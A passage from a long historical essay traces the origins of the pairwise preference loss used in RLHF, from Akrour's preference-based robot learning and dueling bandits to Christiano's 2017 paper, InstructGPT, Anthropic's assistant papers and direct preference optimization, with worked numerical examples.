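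Wilson's team says it borrowed its answer model from Chu and Ghahramani's *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2005). Chu and Ghahramani call their likelihood function new, though for a single pair it has the form of Thurstone's Case V. They test a machine-learning method on benchmark datasets, and their paper has nothing to do with the brain, so their affiliation with the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit in London is not evidence that RLHF has a neuroscientific origin.

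All three of Akrour's papers cite *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data* (2007), by Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh. Its method helped users find a computer image they liked by showing them a few candidates at a time. According to Akrour's team, the method used probit regression, which means fitting a normal curve. So the probabilistic methods that most resembled RLHF used the normal link at the second step back too.

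The logistic link does appear in one work that influenced the 2012 paper. Akrour's rule for choosing the next run approximates one from Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, a study of recommendation systems. They considered users who make errors at a constant rate and users who follow a mixed multinomial logit, a version of the economists' choice model. Akrour's group used neither model of error in 2012. Christiano's team used a logistic curve plus a constant rate of error, but there is no sign that it knew of this precedent, and it seems unlikely that the detail reached the team through two citations without being mentioned.

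Sebag gave her own account of the ancestry in a talk in Paris. Her slides, *Programmation* (Sebag, 2015), list a 1996 experiment on optimizing the taste of coffee, then work on images, recommendations, information retrieval and robots, all as examples of interactive learning and optimization. The list includes no psychologist or statistician who worked on paired comparisons. The slides predate the present form of RLHF by two years, so they can't reflect the later habit of crediting Bradley and Terry.

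### Where the Luce–Shepard name probably came from

One sentence in the 2014 paper is directly relevant to the 2017 formula. Before introducing their straight line, Akrour and colleagues write that researchers usually model a user's answers with either normally distributed noise or "the Luce-Shepard model". They cite Chu and Ghahramani as well as Wilson's team for the first, and Luce's book and Shepard's 1957 article for the second.

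Christiano's team uses the same joint name and cites the same two works, and its early preprint also called the formula standard. The simplest explanation is that someone on the team read the name in a paper that the team had cited two pages earlier and whose basic approach it says it followed.

The two papers share three details (the Luce–Shepard name, the pair of references and the remark about common use), and Christiano's team had evidently read the earlier paper with care. This is much better evidence than a similar phrase in a cognitive science paper of 2023, but it isn't proof. The two papers spell Shepard's name differently and cite different editions of Luce's book. Akrour's team also didn't print the Luce–Shepard formula, so whoever wrote down the 2017 version must have known it already or looked it up. If Christiano's team did take the name from the earlier paper, then even this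 term from psychology reached RLHF through machine learning.

### Preferences without a reward

Some researchers who worked on preferences did not want to turn them into a reward. Johannes Fürnkranz, Eyke Hüllermeier and colleagues set out a general theory in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012). They objected that numerical rewards can be arbitrary, and gave the example of a simulated cancer treatment in which the patient's death carried a reward of −60. Nobody can say why it should be −60 rather than −600, but the number affects which treatment the system learns.

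Their framework needs only a partial order over policies, so some pairs can have no order. The learner ranks the actions available in each state from most to least promising. To find out which action is better, the algorithm tries each one, follows its current policy to the end, and compares the outcomes. Wilson and colleagues pointed out that this procedure involves no expert and relies on knowing the reward function.

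Christiano's team accurately cites this work by Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier's group as research on the general problem of learning from preferences. The group was trying to do without numerical rewards, which RLHF restores, so it contributed a general framework for the problem to the 2017 method. Akrour's group came much closer to the solution.

Two other papers on Christiano's list resemble RLHF. Sugiyama and colleagues (2012) learned a reward for a dialogue system from preferences, seven years before OpenAI finished its first project of this kind with language models. Wirth and colleagues (2016) learned policies from preferences without needing a model of how the environment responds to actions, which many earlier methods required. Christiano's method doesn't need such a model either, so a reviewer understandably thought Wirth's and Christiano's papers were similar. Christiano's team cited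 both earlier papers in 2017 but didn't say that it took anything specific from either, so the citations show only that the team knew the work.

### What the 2017 team added

The largest change was in the scorer. Akrour's scores were weighted sums of features, so they depended on having suitable features. Christiano and colleagues describe those features as hand-coded. This fits the 2014 pole experiment, in which Akrour's team represented the pole's movements with nine fixed features, but not the 2011 and 2012 papers, in which a clustering program built the features from the robot's logs. Clustering had a different limitation, because the number of clusters could grow exponentially as the team made them finer. Christiano's network learned from the observations themselves, and for the Atari games it calculated each reward from the last four.

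A network with many weights needs more data than a sum of a few features. Akrour's methods solved most of their tasks with between 2 and 30 comparisons, whereas Christiano's team used hundreds for a robot and thousands for a game. Short clips made it practical to collect this many. Christiano's team found that people could compare clips nearly as quickly as single states, and that the answers helped a good deal more. Wilson's team had already introduced short clips, and Christiano's team extended their use to real people and to clips without a common starting point.

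Christiano's team claimed that its experiments took less than ten times as much human time as Akrour's. Akrour's experts were mostly programs, so the comparison must be with the time that people would have needed. The team's advance was therefore larger than its wording suggests, because it showed that contractors given one or two sentences of instruction could do a job that earlier researchers had largely simulated.

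The tasks were also much harder than those in earlier work. The team included one simple balancing task to represent that earlier level of difficulty, but other tasks involved robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. Because the reward changed while the agent was learning, the team chose reinforcement learning algorithms that cope well with changing rewards.

It also kept collecting comparisons throughout training, which turned out to be important because training on a fixed reward model favours behaviour that the model overrates. New comparisons can correct those mistakes. In Pong, agents that trained on a fixed model sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so rallies could go on for ever. Akrour's robots had also alternated between learning a score and acting on it, but their score was a weighted sum of familiar states, which left less room for such mistakes.

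### Do people choose by summed reward?

The 2017 formula assumes that a person prefers the clip with more reward in it. Knox and colleagues dispute this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In the mountain car task, for example, the usual reward is −1 for every step until the car reaches the top. Two ten-step clips in which the car never gets there both total −10, so someone who chose by summed reward would have to guess. But if the car rocks back and forth to gain speed in one clip and sits in the valley in the other, most people would surely prefer the first.

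Knox's alternative, which also counts what the agent can still collect after a clip, amounts to judging clips by regret, or how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. If V is the largest total still available from a state and chance plays no part, the regret of a clip is

V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)).

Suppose both cars start where the best possible total is −100. The first car drives perfectly for ten steps, so the best possible total from there is −90, and its regret is −100 − (−10 − 90) = 0. The second car makes no progress in ten steps, so its best possible total is still −100, and its regret is −100 − (−10 − 100) = 10. Putting the difference of 10 into the logistic function gives the first clip a probability above 99.99 per cent of being preferred.

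Wilson's model partly resembles Knox's proposal. Its expert compares each clip with what a good policy would have done from the same state, so the expert would also prefer the clip of the car gaining speed. Christiano's team adopted Wilson's use of clips but changed the rule for judging them, and Knox's proposal restores part of Wilson's rule.

One result from the 2017 experiments hints that people don't judge by summed reward. In the driving game Enduro, the contractors tended to favour any progress towards overtaking another car, although the game gives points only for overtaking. The team thought these preferences gave the agent useful guidance.

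One mathematical reason the method may have worked so well despite its wrong assumption is that the fitted scores still favour the best moves. In the mountain car example, the network can reproduce the person's choices by giving each step of the first clip 0 and each step of the second −1, since the totals of 0 and −10 differ by 10, just as the regrets do. These scores measure how far each move falls short of the best one available, rather than the game's rewards. An agent that maximizes them will still drive well in the same valley, because only the best moves score 0. But if the shape of the valley changes, the best moves change too, and the fitted scores are no longer correct, while a reward of −1 per step still would be.

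When all clips have the same length, choices based on summed rewards also don't determine the level of the rewards. In mountain car, adding 2 to the reward for every step would leave every choice between clips as likely as before. But it would change the reward per step from −1 to +1, and the agent would then do best by never reaching the top. Shifting the rewards to a mean of zero, as Christiano's team did, picks one level, but not necessarily the right one.

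Knox and colleagues prove that their regret model, given unlimited choices made according to regret, recovers a reward function that leads to the same best behaviour as the true one. They also prove that the summed-reward model lacks this guarantee in several settings. They then taught volunteers a delivery game on a grid, including what each event was worth, and asked them to compare short clips. The regret model predicted the volunteers' choices better, and the rewards it learned produced behaviour that suited their goals better.

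Knowing the true rewards made this a clean test, but a person can see the best route on a small grid. In a harder task, people may have little idea of the best possible future, so they can't judge how far a clip falls short of it. Regret also takes a lot of computation, because V depends on the reward function and the learner has to estimate V again whenever the fitted rewards change. With a deep network and an Atari game, this would add a great deal of work to a method whose main attraction was its efficiency.

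The disagreement matters much less for complete runs. If two runs begin in the same state and both continue to the end, V(start) is the same for both and no reward remains to be collected, so the difference in regret equals the difference in summed reward. Complete chatbot answers to the same question also meet this condition if the conversation ends there. Akrour's group largely avoided the problem because it compared whole runs. Short clips made human judgement practical for deep reinforcement learning but left it unclear what people were judging.

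## Choosing which pairs to compare

A thousand clips of a robot make 499,500 possible pairs, but in the 2017 experiments people judged only 700 pairs for each robot task, so the choice of pairs matters. The reward model gains almost nothing from a comparison if it can already predict the answer with confidence. Dueling bandits, a field of machine learning, is about choosing which two options to compare next, and its papers also use the logistic link. The field is a plausible ancestor of RLHF, although Christiano's team cites nothing from it.

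### Asking where the reward models disagree

For each task, Christiano and colleagues normally trained three reward models instead of one. Each model learned from its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons occurred twice in a sample and others not at all. Models trained this way tend to agree about behaviour that many comparisons cover and to differ about the rest. The team chose pairs in three steps:

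1. Draw ten times as many pairs of clips as the person will see.
2. Have each reward model predict which clip of each pair the person will prefer.
3. Show the person the pairs on which the predictions vary most.

Suppose the models give these probabilities that the person will choose the first clip:

| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.107 |
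| Second | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.002 |
| Third | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

If the team could ask only one question, it would ask about the first pair. The answer for the third pair is harder to predict, but all three models give each option about an even chance, and if they are right, a person's answer would be mostly chance.

The team describes its method as similar to one in *Active Reward Learning*, the 2014 paper by Christian Daniel and colleagues. Daniel's robot learned to grasp objects and asked a person to rate only some of its attempts. The person rated each of these on its own, so Daniel's team had no pairs to choose. The 2017 team adopted the more general idea of asking for feedback where the learned reward is uncertain. Measuring that uncertainty by disagreement is an older idea. In 1992 Sebastian Seung, Manfred Opper and Haim Sompolinsky, whom the 2017 paper doesn't cite, proposed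 "query by committee", in which several models learn from the same data and the next question is one they disagree on.

Choosing pairs by disagreement did not always help. When the team kept the three models but drew pairs at random, the agents learned better in some tasks. Another test used random pairs and a single model, and comparing it with the first shows what the extra models contribute apart from choosing pairs. In both tests, a program that never made mistakes judged the pairs. The team averaged five runs per robot task and three per Atari game, so some of the differences could be luck.

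"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" calls its selection rule a crude approximation. The team would have preferred to ask the question whose answer would be most useful, and disagreement between the models is a poor guide to usefulness. The models may disagree sharply about two clips of a robot lying on its back, but once the robot has learned to walk, it hardly matters which clip was better. The rule also judges each pair separately, so it can pick several pairs that provide nearly the same information. Either problem might explain the bad results, though the team didn't test for them.

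The team also varied how often it asked for comparisons. It began with clips from an untrained agent, then asked less often as training went on, with the rate falling by about half each time the number of training steps doubled.

### Duels between search engines

In the ordinary bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payoffs and sees what each pull pays. In *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (2009), Yue, Broder and colleagues studied a version in which the gambler picks two machines and learns only which one did better.

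The dueling-bandits paper was motivated by search engines. A company installs a search system that comes with several ranking functions, and nobody knows which one suits its documents. In 2008, Filip Radlinski, Madhu Kurup and Thorsten Joachims had shown how to compare two such functions by interleaving, or mixing both sets of results into one list. If one function supplied the first, third and fifth results and the user clicks on the third and fifth, that function wins the comparison. Joachims also co-wrote the dueling-bandits paper, so the field can be traced to the research on clicks that produced his ranking support vector machine.

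The users of such a system are real employees with work to do, so every duel between two bad ranking functions wastes somebody's time. Yue's team measured the waste as regret. If the best function b* beats function b with probability 1/2 + ε(b*, b), then a duel between b and c adds

ε(b*, b) + ε(b*, c)

to the total. Suppose the best function beats b 70 per cent of the time and c 80 per cent of the time. A duel between b and c costs 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, and a duel between the best function and c costs 0.3. Comparing the best function with itself costs nothing, and this is how a successful learner spends the rest of its time. (The team also defined a weaker regret, which counts only the better of the two functions in each duel.)

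Their simpler algorithm, Interleaved Filter 1, finds the best of K functions like this:

1. Pick one function at random as the candidate.
2. Let the candidate duel each remaining function in turn, and keep count of the results.
3. After t duels against an opponent, put a margin of √(log(1/δ) / t) around the candidate's share of wins, where δ is 1/(T × K²) and T is the total number of duels planned.
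4. Discard any opponent that the candidate beats by more than the margin.
5. If an opponent beats the candidate by more than the margin, discard the candidate, make that opponent the new candidate and start counting again.
6. Stop when only one function is left.

With five functions and 10,000 planned duels, log(1/δ) is 12.4. If the candidate is the best function and its observed share of wins matches the true one, it gets rid of its opponents at these points:

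| Candidate's share of wins | Duels before the opponent goes | Regret from those duels |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78 | 31 |
| 70% | 311 | 62 |
| 60% | 1,243 | 124 |

A function much worse than the best adds more regret per duel but is eliminated sooner, so functions close to the best cause most of the regret. When a candidate loses, a second version of the algorithm also discards every function that had won fewer duels against that candidate than it had lost, even if the difference was less than the margin. Yue's team proved that the expected regret of this version is at most a constant times (K / ε) × log T, where ε is the best function's lead over the second best, and that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The journal version, *The K-armed dueling bandits problem* (2012), presents the same framework.

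### A logistic link without a reward model

The proofs assume that the win probabilities meet two conditions. The functions must have a true order from best to worst. And if b is better than c and c is better than d, then b's lead over d (its probability of winning minus 0.5) must be at least as large as each of the other two leads and no larger than their sum. The Bradley–Terry model meets both conditions. In the RankNet example, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.69, the leads are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.19. Yue and colleagues name the model as one that qualifies, along with one based on the normal curve, but cite no source for either. They also list the taste of food among the things that people can compare but not measure, apparently unaware that Bradley had come to the model from taste tests.

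The full formula appears in a companion paper. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, let the learner choose among all possible weights w for a ranking function. They assumed that each choice of weights has a hidden value v(w), and that w beats w′ with probability

σ(v(w) − v(w′)).

They describe the logistic function as one common choice for σ and use it in their simulations. With that choice, the formula is the same as in RLHF.

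But their algorithm never estimates v. It creates a new version by adding a step in a random direction to the current weights, then compares the two versions in a duel. If the new version wins, the current weights move a small distance in that direction; otherwise they don't change. The algorithm needs only the result of each duel, not the logistic curve that describes the imagined user. For example, suppose the current weights are (2, 1), the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the trial step is 1 and the learning step is 0.01. The new version then has weights of (2.6, 1.8), and if it wins, the current weights become (2.006, 1.008).

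The main argument against dueling bandits as the source of the loss is therefore that neither 2009 paper contains it. A team that borrowed from them would have got a way to choose duels and a standard assumption about users, but no method for fitting scores. Yue's team itself distinguishes its work from learning to rank, which trains on preferences between individual items, such as pages, whereas the team's duels compare whole ranking functions. RLHF resembles learning to rank in this respect.

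The two teams also differed in what they lost by showing people bad options. Christiano's contractors were paid the same for comparing two bad clips as two good ones, and watching the robot perform badly harmed nobody. Yue's team contrasts its problem with earlier work on finding the largest of several items from unreliable comparisons, where every comparison carries the same penalty. Christiano's problem was like the earlier one in this respect, so his team had little use for an algorithm designed to protect users from bad options.

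The two fields were connected before 2017. In 2014, Róbert Busa-Fekete, Eyke Hüllermeier and colleagues published a method that searches for good policies by comparing runs in pairs and dropping the losers, without fitting a reward. Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier also surveyed dueling bandits that year. Rémi Munos co-wrote two papers on dueling bandits in 2014 and by 2017 was at DeepMind, as was half of Christiano's team. He is not among the nine people the team thanks for reading drafts, and no account connects him with the formula. On this evidence, dueling bandits developed in parallel, partly from the same research on ranking.

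### When nothing wins every duel

Most early work on dueling bandits assumed that one option beats all the others. Such an option is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French theorist of voting. A group of people may have no Condorcet winner even if each of them is perfectly consistent. Suppose that users rank three answers like this:

| Share of users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
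|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | C |
| 35% | B | C | A |
| 25% | C | A | B |

Of the users, 65 per cent prefer A to B (the first and third groups), 75 per cent prefer B to C, and 60 per cent prefer C to A. Whichever answer a chatbot gives, there is another that most users prefer.

Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, proposed a solution from game theory. They allow the learner to choose at random and look for a set of probabilities that wins at least half the time against every option. They call this the von Neumann winner, because John von Neumann's theorem about two-player games guarantees that it exists. For a cycle of three, one can calculate it by hand:

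1. Subtract the losing share from the winning share in each duel. This gives 0.3 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C, and 0.2 for C over A.
2. Give each answer a weight equal to the margin in the duel it takes no part in. A gets 0.5, B gets 0.2 and C gets 0.3.
3. Divide the weights by their total, which is already 1 here.

A chatbot that answers A half the time, B a fifth of the time and C the rest wins against a rival that always answers A with probability

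0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.25 + 0.07 + 0.18 = 0.50.

The same calculation gives 0.50 against B and against C.

If these users compare every pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on their choices ranks the answers by total wins. B wins 35 per cent of the time against A and 75 per cent against C, which is slightly more in total than A's 65 per cent against B and 40 per cent against C. The fitted scores are about 0.07 for A, 0.13 for B and −0.20 for C. An agent that maximizes the score will always answer B, although B has the smallest weight in the von Neumann winner and 65 per cent of users prefer A to B.

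The favourite also depends on which pairs people see. Suppose we add a fourth answer that is an exact copy of B, and the two copies tie. A now collects 0.65 + 0.65 + 0.40 = 1.70, and each copy of B collects 0.35 + 0.50 + 0.75 = 1.60. A wins, although nobody's preferences have changed. Dudík and colleagues reject two other definitions of a winner because copies can change the result. Under their own definition, the two copies of B share the weight of 0.2. The problem is realistic in RLHF, because an agent in training produces many near-copies of its favourite behaviour. A different selection of pairs can change which answer the reward model scores highest when people's choices are circular, but it affects only the accuracy of the scores if the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

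How often this happens is less certain. Carterette's assessors almost never made circular judgements of search results, but those were individuals' judgements, and reward models pool judgements from many people. Dudík's team drew sets of ranking functions from a collection of 136 and simulated users who wanted general information on a topic. The chance that one function beat all the others fell quickly as the sets grew. In more than a million such sets, however, the von Neumann winner never mixed more than five functions, and in the vast majority it consisted of one or three. Simulated clicks may not match real ones, so these figures don't show how common cycles are in judgements of chatbots.

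"Contextual" in the title refers to information the learner receives before it acts, such as a user's query. In a language model, the context would be the question, the actions the possible answers, and a policy the model itself. Two copies of one learning algorithm can find the winner by playing against each other, each choosing actions to beat the other's. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) covers this among the extensions of the basic problem.

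Like the pairwise loss, the von Neumann winner was invented more than once. Dudík's team presented it as new, but voting theorists already knew the idea. Germain Kreweras had described it in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied it in 1984 under the name "maximal lotteries".

### Theory for a method already in use

After 2017, researchers began to apply dueling bandits to RLHF deliberately. Aldo Pacchiano, Aadirupa Saha and Jonathan Lee named the connection in the title of their 2021 paper, *Dueling RL*. Their learner runs two policies in each round and receives only the result of which run was better. They assume that the probability of one run being preferred is a logistic function of the difference between the two runs' scores, and that each score is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so average regret per round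 halves when the number of rounds quadruples. Saha had worked on dueling bandits before, and the paper is a documented borrowing from that field, made four years after the RLHF method it explains.

In 2023, Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao studied learning from a fixed set of comparisons. For scores that are weighted sums of features, they proved that minimizing the pairwise loss recovers the true scores as the data grow. Training an agent on the estimated scores can still fail. If every answer has its own score and one answer has won the only comparison it was in, minimizing the loss pushes its score up without limit, and the agent will choose it. To prevent this, they lower uncertain scores. Christiano's team instead responded to uncertainty by asking a person, which is better when a person is still available. Zhu's team discusses dueling bandits as related work and takes its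 formula from the Bradley-Terry and Luce models.

Munos himself is the clearest personal link. In late 2023 he and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, named after the equilibrium in game theory. They replace the reward model with a network that takes two answers and predicts which one people will prefer, so it can represent circular preferences. They look for a policy that no other policy beats. Apart from a penalty for straying from the starting model, this is the von Neumann winner, which for the users in the example would be the mixture of 50, 20 and 30 per cent.

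Self-play preference optimization, a method from 2024, needs only one policy. The policy produces several answers to a question, a judge compares them with one another, and each answer's share of wins becomes its reward. An answer that beats six of nine others gets 0.67. Its developers call their target the minimax winner, a term from voting theory, and cite Dudík's work.

Christiano had already reached the same equilibrium in his blog post on comparisons, and he also pointed out there that one learning system can play both sides. The post cites neither dueling bandits nor voting theory. He would hardly have needed either, since anyone trained in learning theory knows von Neumann's theorem, so he most likely reinvented the idea independently.

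## How the loss passed to language models, and what its users cite

After 2017, the pairwise loss moved from simulated robots and video games to language models in about two years, mostly through the work of people who had already used it. They changed the question they asked human judges several times but barely changed the formula. The names they cited for it changed much more, so their papers help to show how people came to trace the loss to the earlier work they now credit.

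### From clips to text

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) still worked with video games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their agent first imitated a human player, then learned from comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. The demonstrations typically halved the human time needed. The team kept the 2017 formula, including counting a tie as half a vote for each clip, but stopped choosing pairs by how much the reward models disagreed about them. That method worked no better than choosing pairs at random, and it slowed the updates.

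A year later, at OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a language model on people's choices between texts. In some tasks the model continued a passage from a book in a cheerful or vividly descriptive way, and in others it summarized news articles or posts from the website Reddit. Labellers picked the best of four texts, because reading the passage takes time and four options make better use of it than two. If the texts have scores r_1 to r_4, the probability of choosing text b is

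exp(r_b) / (exp(r_1) + exp(r_2) + exp(r_3) + exp(r_4)),

and the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. If the chosen text has a score of 1.2 and the other three have 0.2 each, the probability is 0.475 and the loss is 0.744. A model that guessed would have a probability of 0.25 and a loss of 1.386.

With two texts, this is the pairwise loss. With four, it is Luce's choice rule for a longer menu, and it mishandles near-duplicates, as in the example of the commuter and the red and blue buses. Language models often produce near-duplicates. In one sample that Ziegler's team printed, all three continuations from the trained model have a policeman smiling at his visitors. Suppose three of the four texts are alike in this way, and a reader would prefer any of them to the fourth in 73 per cent of direct comparisons. If the reader sees all four and the choices for the three similar texts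 split evenly, each gets 24.4 per cent and the fourth text gets 26.9. Fitted to these choices alone, the formula scores the fourth text 0.10 higher than the others, although the reader would reject that text in nearly three out of four direct comparisons. Choices from other sets of four would partly correct this error. Ziegler and colleagues don't discuss the error or mention Luce.

The team had first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, and they described the problems with ratings more specifically than Christiano's blog post did. Good labellers often used the scale differently, so the team had to rescale their scores. Many scores were 7 or 8, so careless labellers could pass the quality checks with simple tricks. Ratings also drifted during training, as the texts changed and labellers got used to the new ones. People also often disagreed when choosing between texts. Two members of the team agreed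 on the best of four texts only about 60 per cent of the time, and pairs of labellers agreed on 38 per cent of the cheerful continuations and 46 per cent of the Reddit summaries.

After training on 5,000 choices, the models that continued stories beat the original model in 86 to 88 per cent of comparisons. The summarizing models mostly learned to copy whole sentences, perhaps because labellers could check a copied sentence quickly and knew that it was accurate.

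Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, went back to pairs. Their labellers compared two summaries of a Reddit post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were, but the loss uses only which summary they preferred. The team wrote the loss in its now usual form and described the score as a prediction of log odds. In an appendix, they report that some summaries they had discarded for being too short or too long scored at least 0.5 lower than the rest on average, which they translate as about 1.6 times less likely to be preferred. Strictly, the odds fall by that factor. If two summaries have equal scores and one then loses 0.5, its chance of being preferred falls from 50 per cent to 38.

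In both projects the reward model gives one score to a complete text, so the loss no longer sums rewards over the steps of a clip. The reward model therefore doesn't have to assign credit to individual words, though the reinforcement learning algorithm still does.

### Rankings and pairs that nobody compared

For InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, OpenAI asked labellers to rank between four and nine answers to a question. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), this was to collect comparisons faster. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. When the team shuffled all these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted, learning its training examples too closely, after a single pass. Each answer in a ranking of nine occurs in eight pairs, so the model was in effect seeing it eight times. The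 team solved this by processing all pairs from one ranking together and averaging their losses. The model then has to read each answer only once.

Even after this repair, the pairs are not independent, though the maximum-likelihood argument for the loss assumes they are. If three answers had scores of 2, 1 and 0 and the three comparisons were independent, the probability that all of them agreed with the order of the scores would be 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.881 = 0.471. Circular results would have a probability of about 13 per cent, but a labeller who ranks the answers cannot produce them. The Plackett–Luce model avoids this by treating a ranking as a series of choices, in which the labeller picks the best of the three answers and then the better of the remaining two. It gives the same ranking a probability of 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. The InstructGPT team kept the pairwise loss, as RankNet's developers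 did when they turned graded web pages into pairs.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, a company founded by several former OpenAI researchers, took the loss further from its original use. To prepare a reward model for training on expensive human comparisons, they first trained it on public data from Reddit, from Wikipedia edits that other users had reverted as vandalism, and from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They treated popular answers and unvandalized text as the preferred items in each pair. As in Rendle's recommendation system, nobody needed to have compared the two items side by side.

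Askell's team even turned questions with right and wrong answers into pairs, so they could train one network on every kind of data. They admit that predicting correctness directly would be more natural. Training on pairs worked much better than imitating good examples when quality varied by degree, as with summaries, but the two methods performed similarly when an answer was simply right or wrong.

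The team also used this loss to rate language models. Contractors talked to two models at once and chose between their replies, and the team fitted one Elo score per model to about 6,000 of these choices. This is Zermelo's problem with chatbots in place of chess players. Because the team fitted the Elo scores and the reward model with the same equation, the relation between a rating list and a reward model is unusually easy to see.

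### Testing the curve on people

Christiano's team had assumed the logistic curve without checking it against people's choices. Anthropic checked it in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers chose between two replies at each turn of a conversation. The team discarded choices marked with the weakest degree of preference on the scale and counted all the others equally, so the data contained no ties.

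To test the curve, the team sorted pairs of replies that were not used to train the reward model by their difference in score. If the logistic link is right, people should choose the higher-scoring reply in 73 per cent of pairs with a difference of 1, and in 88 per cent of pairs with a difference of 2. The results for a reward model trained only on helpfulness were very close to this curve. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident, meaning that people chose the higher-scoring reply a little more often than the scores implied.

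This is the best evidence in these papers that reward differences correspond to the choice probabilities the formula gives, but it is weaker support for the logistic curve than it looks. Maximum likelihood adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the choices, so a flexible network will tend to pass the test on similar data even if people choose by some other rule. A network trained with Thurstone's normal curve would probably have passed a similar test. To test Luce's axiom, the team would have needed many judgements of the same three replies, A, B and C, to check whether the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C equal the odds of A over C.

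The agreement also holds only for replies like those in the data. The Anthropic team found serious failures when training pushed scores much higher. Stiennon's team had likewise found that light training against the reward model improved summaries, but that after very heavy training people tended to prefer the summaries with lower scores.

The Anthropic team treats scores, Elo points and win rates as interchangeable, and gives a conversion of about 174 Elo points per unit of reward. The team evidently understood the connection with chess ratings, but that is not evidence of where the loss came from.

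### The loss without a separate reward model

By 2023 the loss no longer needed a reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to apply it to the language model itself. They start from the usual aim of RLHF, which is to maximize the reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. Let π(y) be the probability that the trained model gives to answer y, and π_ref(y) the probability under the starting model. The best possible model for a given reward r then satisfies

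π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β × log Z.

Z is a sum over every possible answer to the question, so nobody can calculate it in practice. But it is the same for two answers to one question, and the pairwise loss contains only the difference between their rewards. Z therefore cancels, and the loss becomes

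−log σ(β × log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β × log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))).

Suppose β is 0.5, and training has made the chosen answer twice as likely as at the start and the rejected answer half as likely. The two terms are 0.5 × log 2 = 0.347 and 0.5 × log 0.5 = −0.347. Their difference is 0.693, so the person's choice gets a probability of two thirds, and the loss is 0.405. Training on this loss adjusts the language model directly, without a reinforcement learning stage. This method did at least as well as the older procedure in experiments on summaries, short dialogues and the mood of film reviews, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

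For direct preference optimization, the subtraction of scores is more important than the logistic curve. The method relies on the pairwise loss staying the same when a constant is added to every score for one question, which is why Z cancels. Z would also cancel with Thurstone's normal curve, or any other link function that depends only on the difference between scores. It would not cancel with the classifier that Sun's team proposed as an alternative, because that classifier does not use the difference.

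### What eight papers cite

The table below compares the 2017 paper, in its current version, with the seven later ones:

| Work | What the judge does | Named at the loss | Older traditions named elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2017 paper | Picks the better of two clips | Bradley–Terry, Luce–Shepard, Elo | Preference-based reinforcement learning |
| Ibarz and colleagues, 2018 | Picks the better of two clips | Bradley–Terry, Elo | Preference-based reinforcement learning |
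| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Picks the best of four texts | The 2017 paper | Human feedback in language processing |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Picks the better of two summaries | Nothing | Learning to rank; human feedback in language processing |
| Askell and colleagues, 2021 | Picks the better of two texts; public data also supply pairs | The 2017 paper | Elo, for rating whole models |
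| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022 | Ranks four to nine answers | Stiennon's paper | Human feedback in language processing |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022 | Picks one of two replies | Nothing; the training follows Askell's paper | Elo, for rating whole models |
| Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | Picks the better of two answers | Bradley–Terry, with Plackett–Luce for rankings | Dueling bandits; preference-based reinforcement learning |

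None of the eight teams names Thurstone, RankNet or dueling bandits beside the formula. From 2019 to 2022, they name no older tradition there. Each team relies on a recent predecessor, which is ordinary practice and probably an accurate record of where it got the loss. A reader tracing the formula back from the InstructGPT paper has to go through Stiennon's, Ziegler's and Christiano's papers before reaching Bradley and Terry. The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "obliteration by incorporation" for the general process by which an idea becomes so familiar that people stop citing its origin.

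Rafailov and colleagues cited Bradley and Terry again in 2023 and also applied the name to earlier work. They wrote that the teams that trained models to summarize and follow instructions fitted rewards "under a preference model such as the Bradley-Terry model". This is mathematically correct for pairs, but neither Ziegler's team nor Stiennon's cited Bradley and Terry or mentioned the model. The retrospective attribution is minor and harmless, but a reader who knew these projects only from the 2023 summary would think their developers had started from Bradley and Terry's 1952 model.

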